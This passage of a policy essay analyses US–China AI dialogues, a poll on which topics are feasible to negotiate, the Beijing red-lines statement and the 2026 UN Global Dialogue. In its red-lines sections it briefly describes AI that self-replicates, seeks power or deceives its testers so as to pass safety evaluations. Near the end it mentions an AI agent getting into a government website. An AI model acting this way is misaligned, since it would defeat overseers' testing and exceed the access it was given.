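He took some of the topics from press coverage of the planned official dialogue and others from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for common ground between the two countries. Respondents scored each of 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between governments could make meaningful progress, and value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

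Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

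When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or forthcoming models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. He suggests a working group that would start with information sharing that takes little effort, then move on to closer cooperation.

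The Track II group may have been more hopeful because its members knew more about AI, or because they had spent less time in failed negotiations. They had also chosen to join such dialogues, which people who think dialogue is pointless rarely do. Kimmel mentions "Plan A", a proposal for a pause in AI training by 2029 under an agreement with China, as the sort of idea a former negotiator would find unrealistic. China might see the proposal as a covert attempt to hold it back.

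Thirteen people are too few to show what either profession thinks. Kimmel recruited the former officials through his own professional contacts and the Track II group through contacts and referrals, so people who share his outlook are probably over-represented. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, which could easily reverse the order of two topics. The Track II group's higher scores on nearly every topic are stronger evidence of a difference between the groups, but weaker than they look, because the same six people rated every topic and one or two optimists could have raised the average throughout.

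Neither group consisted of Chinese officials, although feasibility depends on them as much as on the Americans. The poll is still a useful warning to organisers that people who develop proposals in unofficial talks may be too confident about what negotiators can achieve. Kimmel advises them to adapt their message to officials who have sat through years of difficult meetings.

His results also resemble some of what the governments did, but this is not evidence that the poll influenced them. Bessent had named non-state actors as a priority in May. In Shenzhen the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which governments had been discussing since long before the poll.

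### Whether talking serves delay

Some American critics think China benefits from endless negotiations because it can give up very little, present itself as a responsible power and put off changes it dislikes. Kimmel takes this argument seriously and adds that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something positive to announce after a bad summit, and it can delay binding rules.

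The events of November do not fit the simplest form of this objection. On 16 November, two days before Trump reached Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If China hoped the AI dialogue would delay such measures, the dialogue did not delay this one. Talks may be more effective at delaying rules on AI developers, because each government can say it is waiting for the other. But Trump opposed such rules for his own reasons, so there was little for the dialogue to delay.

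Kimmel responds that the two governments should handle their disputes separately. They can discuss export controls in economic talks. Kimmel argues that they will never agree on censorship, so Washington should protect itself in other ways. They can then discuss dangers that both want to reduce, such as terrorists with biological weapons. This is sensible, but the topics are harder to keep separate now that the same two officials are responsible for both trade and AI. A dispute over chips could easily interrupt the discussion of incidents.

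Critics also worry that the two governments mean different things by the same words. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Americans may take this as a promise to protect users, but in Chinese policy the phrase can also refer to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. An agreement on "controllable" AI might therefore commit each government only to what it already wanted.

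Comparing definitions reduces this problem, and unofficial groups have more time for it than ministers do. But some ambiguity is deliberate, because it lets governments sign a text they would otherwise reject. Two governments can live with different ideas of "responsible" AI for years. Ambiguity would be dangerous in incident reporting, however, because they would discover that they disagreed about what counts as an incident only when one failed to notify the other.

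A more practical problem is that officials may not be listening. Some participants have complained that the Trump administration isn't. Scott Kennedy told KPBS that the dialogues provide a "road map" of how each side might react in different situations, but that they need support from both governments to work. He doubts that unofficial groups can make up for a lack of leadership.

The timing supports him, since unofficial dialogues continued during the two years when the official one did not meet, and the official dialogue resumed only after the presidents decided it should. Kimmel would like governments to use outside knowledge more. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on a new US–China Board of Trade, and he suggests doing the same for AI. Officials could ask which safety measures will fail without the other country's help, or which industry practices both governments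 might endorse. Written answers would also leave a record to compare with whatever the governments agreed.

For now, unofficial groups are taking their lead from the official talks. Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee, said before the September summit that its next Track II meeting was a couple of months away. She and her colleagues were waiting to hear what the two presidents would say about AI so that they could use it to start the discussion.

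## The proposal for AI red lines and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In March 2024, two months before the first official US–China talks on AI, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named red lines as one of four priorities for governing AI. Guterres and the scientists wanted to prohibit different things, so their use of the same term does not by itself show that the private meeting influenced the UN.

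### The Beijing list

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), begun at Ditchley Park, continued in Beijing, and this time the scientists proposed where to draw the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, "unduly increase its power and influence", or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. According to Silicon UK, the statement also states that no system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or deceive its creators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

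The rule on deception supports the others, because developers look for dangerous abilities by testing, and a system that could mislead its testers might pass. But some of the lines would be hard to apply. Developers already use AI to write software, including software for building AI, so a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement counts as "approval and assistance". The word "unduly" is even more open to interpretation.

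According to the FAR AI article *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is better evidence of access than anything published about Ditchley, though FAR AI was an organiser and the article does not name the officials. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The organisers chose the guests, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what other experts thought.

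Other organisations soon cited the list. Concordia AI raised it at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and urged governments to define red lines together. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned it in an article on limits to AI behaviour, and ITU listed the Ditchley and Beijing statements as references in its 2025 report on AI governance. At least one UN agency therefore knew of the proposal a year before Guterres spoke.

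At a meeting in Venice later in 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing. An international body could eventually set standards and check that countries were enforcing them, and countries that did not comply might lose access to markets. The scientists also wanted incident reporting and contingency plans. Futurism reported that the signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and called the statement "relatively vague" about the risks.

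The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI deception, according to IDAIS. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part. The group met again in London in 2026 and signed a further declaration.

### The campaign at the General Assembly

More than 200 people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, the think tank The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had helped organise the Ditchley meeting, led the campaign.

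The signatories included Hinton and staff from AI laboratories, according to The Verge Today. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who had all signed the Ditchley statement, also backed the campaign, so it shared several prominent members with the scientists' dialogues. But the campaigners had other precedents to draw on, including the European Union's bans on some uses of AI and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

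Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters that voluntary pledges were not enough and that an independent global institution "with teeth" should eventually enforce the red lines. Russell said that companies could comply by not building artificial general intelligence until they knew how to make it safe. That would amount to an indefinite ban on the product several of them exist to build, which helps explain why governments that want their AI industries to grow have not been quick to agree.

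Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, raised red lines in an address at the General Assembly. Campaigners also spoke that month at AI Safety Connect, an event run by two co-founders of The Future Society. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes a panel on red lines and opening remarks by ministers from Finland and Singapore and officials from India and South Korea. These ministers and officials talked about human rights, public trust and wider access to AI, but none is reported to have mentioned red lines. The campaigners therefore had access to governments but no visible support from them.

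Xiao Qian and Chris Meserole, both from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, were on other panels at the event. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The campaigners still had to decide which red lines they wanted. The Future Society held talks on this in Athens and published the results as *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The subjects included manipulation, children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and human rights. According to the report, its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". The scientists in Beijing had agreed more easily, perhaps because their list was shorter and most of them worked in the same field.

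### The scientific panel and the Dialogue

Meanwhile, the UN was setting up two new bodies. In 2023, Guterres appointed an advisory group of experts on AI, which recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement they adopted in 2024. The General Assembly then created them by consensus on 26 August 2025, in Resolution 79/325.

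The evidence that the advisory group influenced the UN is much stronger than it is for any of the unofficial dialogues. Governments later adopted the group's recommendations, and anyone can compare the texts. But Guterres had appointed the group and asked for its advice, so it did not have to gain access to the UN on its own.

The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, which the United Nations grouped into four clusters for the first session. The themes include safe AI, gaps in countries' capacity to use AI, human rights and "robust human oversight", but not red lines. Governments settled the themes four weeks before the campaign began, so the campaigners had to fit their proposal into an existing agenda.

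The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio and Ressa, two of the best-known supporters of red lines, now co-chair the panel, which is an official UN body.

However, the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in the panel's first report, because they thought this would politicise its evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel did report that AI agents' ability to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. Supporters of red lines can cite this, but opponents can use the same finding to argue for more research. (Bengio was less restrained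 at the Security Council in September, when he called for licences.)

The panel's report shows a drawback of influencing governments through people who take official posts. These people gain authority partly because they stop campaigning, so they may be less able to promote the ideas they arrived with.

### Answers of 300 words

The UN also asked for written contributions before the first session. The submission by CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations working on digital rights, shows that the form had set questions, a list of the seven themes to choose from and a 300-word limit for longer answers. One question was what would make the Dialogue a success.

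Several groups responded by asking for red lines. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called agreed definitions of red lines "a critical outcome". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to recommend which AI uses governments should prohibit.

Others had different priorities. The CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, offered its existing definitions of AI incidents and a common framework for reporting them. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat and wanted developers to be legally liable for their products.

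Bryson's answer shows one advantage of an open consultation. The Beijing statement warns of catastrophe, and people who reject that premise were unlikely to be at the meeting. At the UN, they could object on the same form and at the same length as everyone else.

The UN received more than 1,500 submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). If each contributor had written only two answers at the 300-word limit, the co-chairs would have had more than 900,000 words to read. An unusual proposal could easily be overlooked, especially since a red line is hard to define in 300 words.

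Besides filling in the form, organisations with somebody in New York could reach the organisers more privately by talking to diplomats in person. On 5 February 2026, ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups met for two hours at the United Nations Foundation's New York office to discuss how to use the panel and the Dialogue, according to the meeting's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

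### Two days in Geneva

The first session of the Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities in the speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. On red lines, he said that AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination" and that humans must make the important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He called separately for a ban on autonomous weapons, as he had for years.

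He came closer to the scientists' concerns elsewhere in the speech. He warned that AI systems were making choices with less and less human oversight, and on safety he asked for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems. But he did not propose banning self-replication, power seeking or deception.

| Date | Who | What their red lines would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The scientists in Beijing | AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its creators |
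| April 2026 | Global South Alliance | Uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and society |
| 6 July 2026 | Guterres | AI that strips away dignity or entrenches discrimination, and machines that decide important cases in justice, healthcare and policing |
| After the session | Civil society groups | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal force by AI, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse |

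The last row comes from a report that civil society groups wrote to influence the co-chairs' summary, the session's outcome document. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their requests. The only clear overlap between their list and the Beijing one is weapons of mass destruction. Most of the other items resemble the EU AI Act's restrictions on social scoring, manipulation and some biometric surveillance. The European Commission proposed those bans in 2021, two years before the scientists met at Ditchley.

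People at the UN were therefore using "red lines" for at least two proposals. One would limit what AI systems do by themselves, and the other would limit what governments and companies do with them. The scientists and the campaign may have made the phrase more popular, but Guterres's version is closer to the second, the human rights proposal, which has older sources.

Governments showed little interest in either version. They were the only group in the consultation to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Costa Rica, one of the more specific governments, asked for shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript. The EU wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent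 a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

### What the co-chairs kept

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, were responsible for the summary. López told reporters that they would draw on the written submissions, the earlier consultations and the two days of discussion, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments did not negotiate the text line by line, as they would a declaration. The co-chairs therefore had more freedom to include ideas that some governments disliked, but the summary does not commit anyone to those ideas or to anything else in it.

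An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- the promise of AI for development, if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks
- the need for investment and cooperation to close gaps between countries
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation that includes companies and civil society

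Red lines are not among the areas of convergence in the Co-Chairs' summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* does not list them among the recurring themes either. If the summary mentions them elsewhere, it would be as an idea participants raised, which is a weaker position than an area of convergence.

The civil society groups had timed their report well, since the co-chairs were still writing. Global Partners Digital (2026), which works on human rights and technology, had also asked the co-chairs on 3 July to reflect red lines in the official outcomes. Human rights became one of the four areas, but the UN's own themes already included them. The first two areas match what governments had ranked first. Safety, the top choice of most other groups, does not have its own area.

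The secretary-general included a changed version of the proposal in a speech, but it got no further. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, which is after the campaign's deadline.

### Closed talks and open consultations

The scientists agreed on their Beijing statement in two days, while the UN took nearly three years to go from appointing an advisory group to holding the first session of the Dialogue. A small group can also react faster to a new danger. The scientists could devote the Shanghai meeting to deception because they thought it urgent, whereas the UN co-chairs had to cover seven themes in two days.

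Closed talks also allow more depth. In a small meeting, someone can ask what counts as self-improvement and keep asking until the answer is clear. Speakers at the UN mostly read prepared remarks. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) advised the organisers not to spend the two days on scripted national statements. Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that the session was abstract, though some also called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

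The open consultation has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the Beijing scientists' list. Anyone could contribute to the consultation, and governments from most of the world attended. The scientists represented only themselves, and people who disagreed with them had no way to change the list. Legitimacy matters more for red lines than for a research agenda, because a prohibition binds people who had no part in writing it.

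Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published these as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The experts had a government to receive their conclusions, and they also had an easier job, since a list of research problems does not stop any company from releasing a product.

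The two routes could work in sequence, with a small group drafting precise definitions and then submitting them to an open consultation where others can object. The red-lines campaign did roughly the reverse, winning broad support for having limits before it began to argue about what they should be.

### The countries left out

Track II dialogues between Americans and Chinese do not represent the people of nearly 200 other countries, who will also live with the results. Guterres told the India summit in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He was not talking about expert dialogues, but the objection applies to them too. ITU observes that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

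The best argument for US–China talks is that the two countries hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing power. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A limit on self-improving AI would cover most of the places where anyone could build such systems if both countries enforced it, but very few if 190 other countries adopted it without them.

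This argument is convincing for rules on how companies develop the most powerful systems, but weaker for accidents and misuse, which can happen anywhere. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, an incident channel between the US and China would not have alerted the Australian government. Other countries also have to decide which models to allow in their schools and hospitals, and American and Chinese experts may not think to ask what those countries need.

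The UN Dialogue cannot fully make up for this. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the Dialogue cannot impose constraints on the United States or China and will be most useful for helping other countries make their rules compatible. Both powers are building groups of their own. Washington's Pax Silica initiative on supply chains had 24 signatories after its June summit, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

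Chatham House thinks Costa Rica's proposal could be a realistic start because the measures are technical. Experts surveyed for a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute in July 2026 likewise considered incident reporting and shared risk categories the most feasible subjects, and they trusted companies least. This survey and Kimmel's poll of American experts both measure what experts expect governments to accept, which may differ from what governments would accept.

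The Chinese article on the November talks had suggested nearly the same subjects for Washington and Beijing. If the two governments agree privately on what counts as a serious incident, other countries may have to choose between that definition and the OECD's. Unofficial groups could reduce this risk by publishing their work and inviting people from third countries. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is already public, so it could be submitted to the UN.

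They would need to do so before the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. López said the first summary and the panel's work would be the basis for "common understandings" that governments will decide on that year. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis were appointed as the new co-chairs on 16 October 2026. South Korea has officials who know the subject from its AI summit and its Security Council debate.

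The opportunity may not last. The General Assembly has given the panel three years but has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. Guterres, who made red lines a priority, leaves office at the end of 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor cannot unilaterally abolish the Dialogue but could give it less attention.
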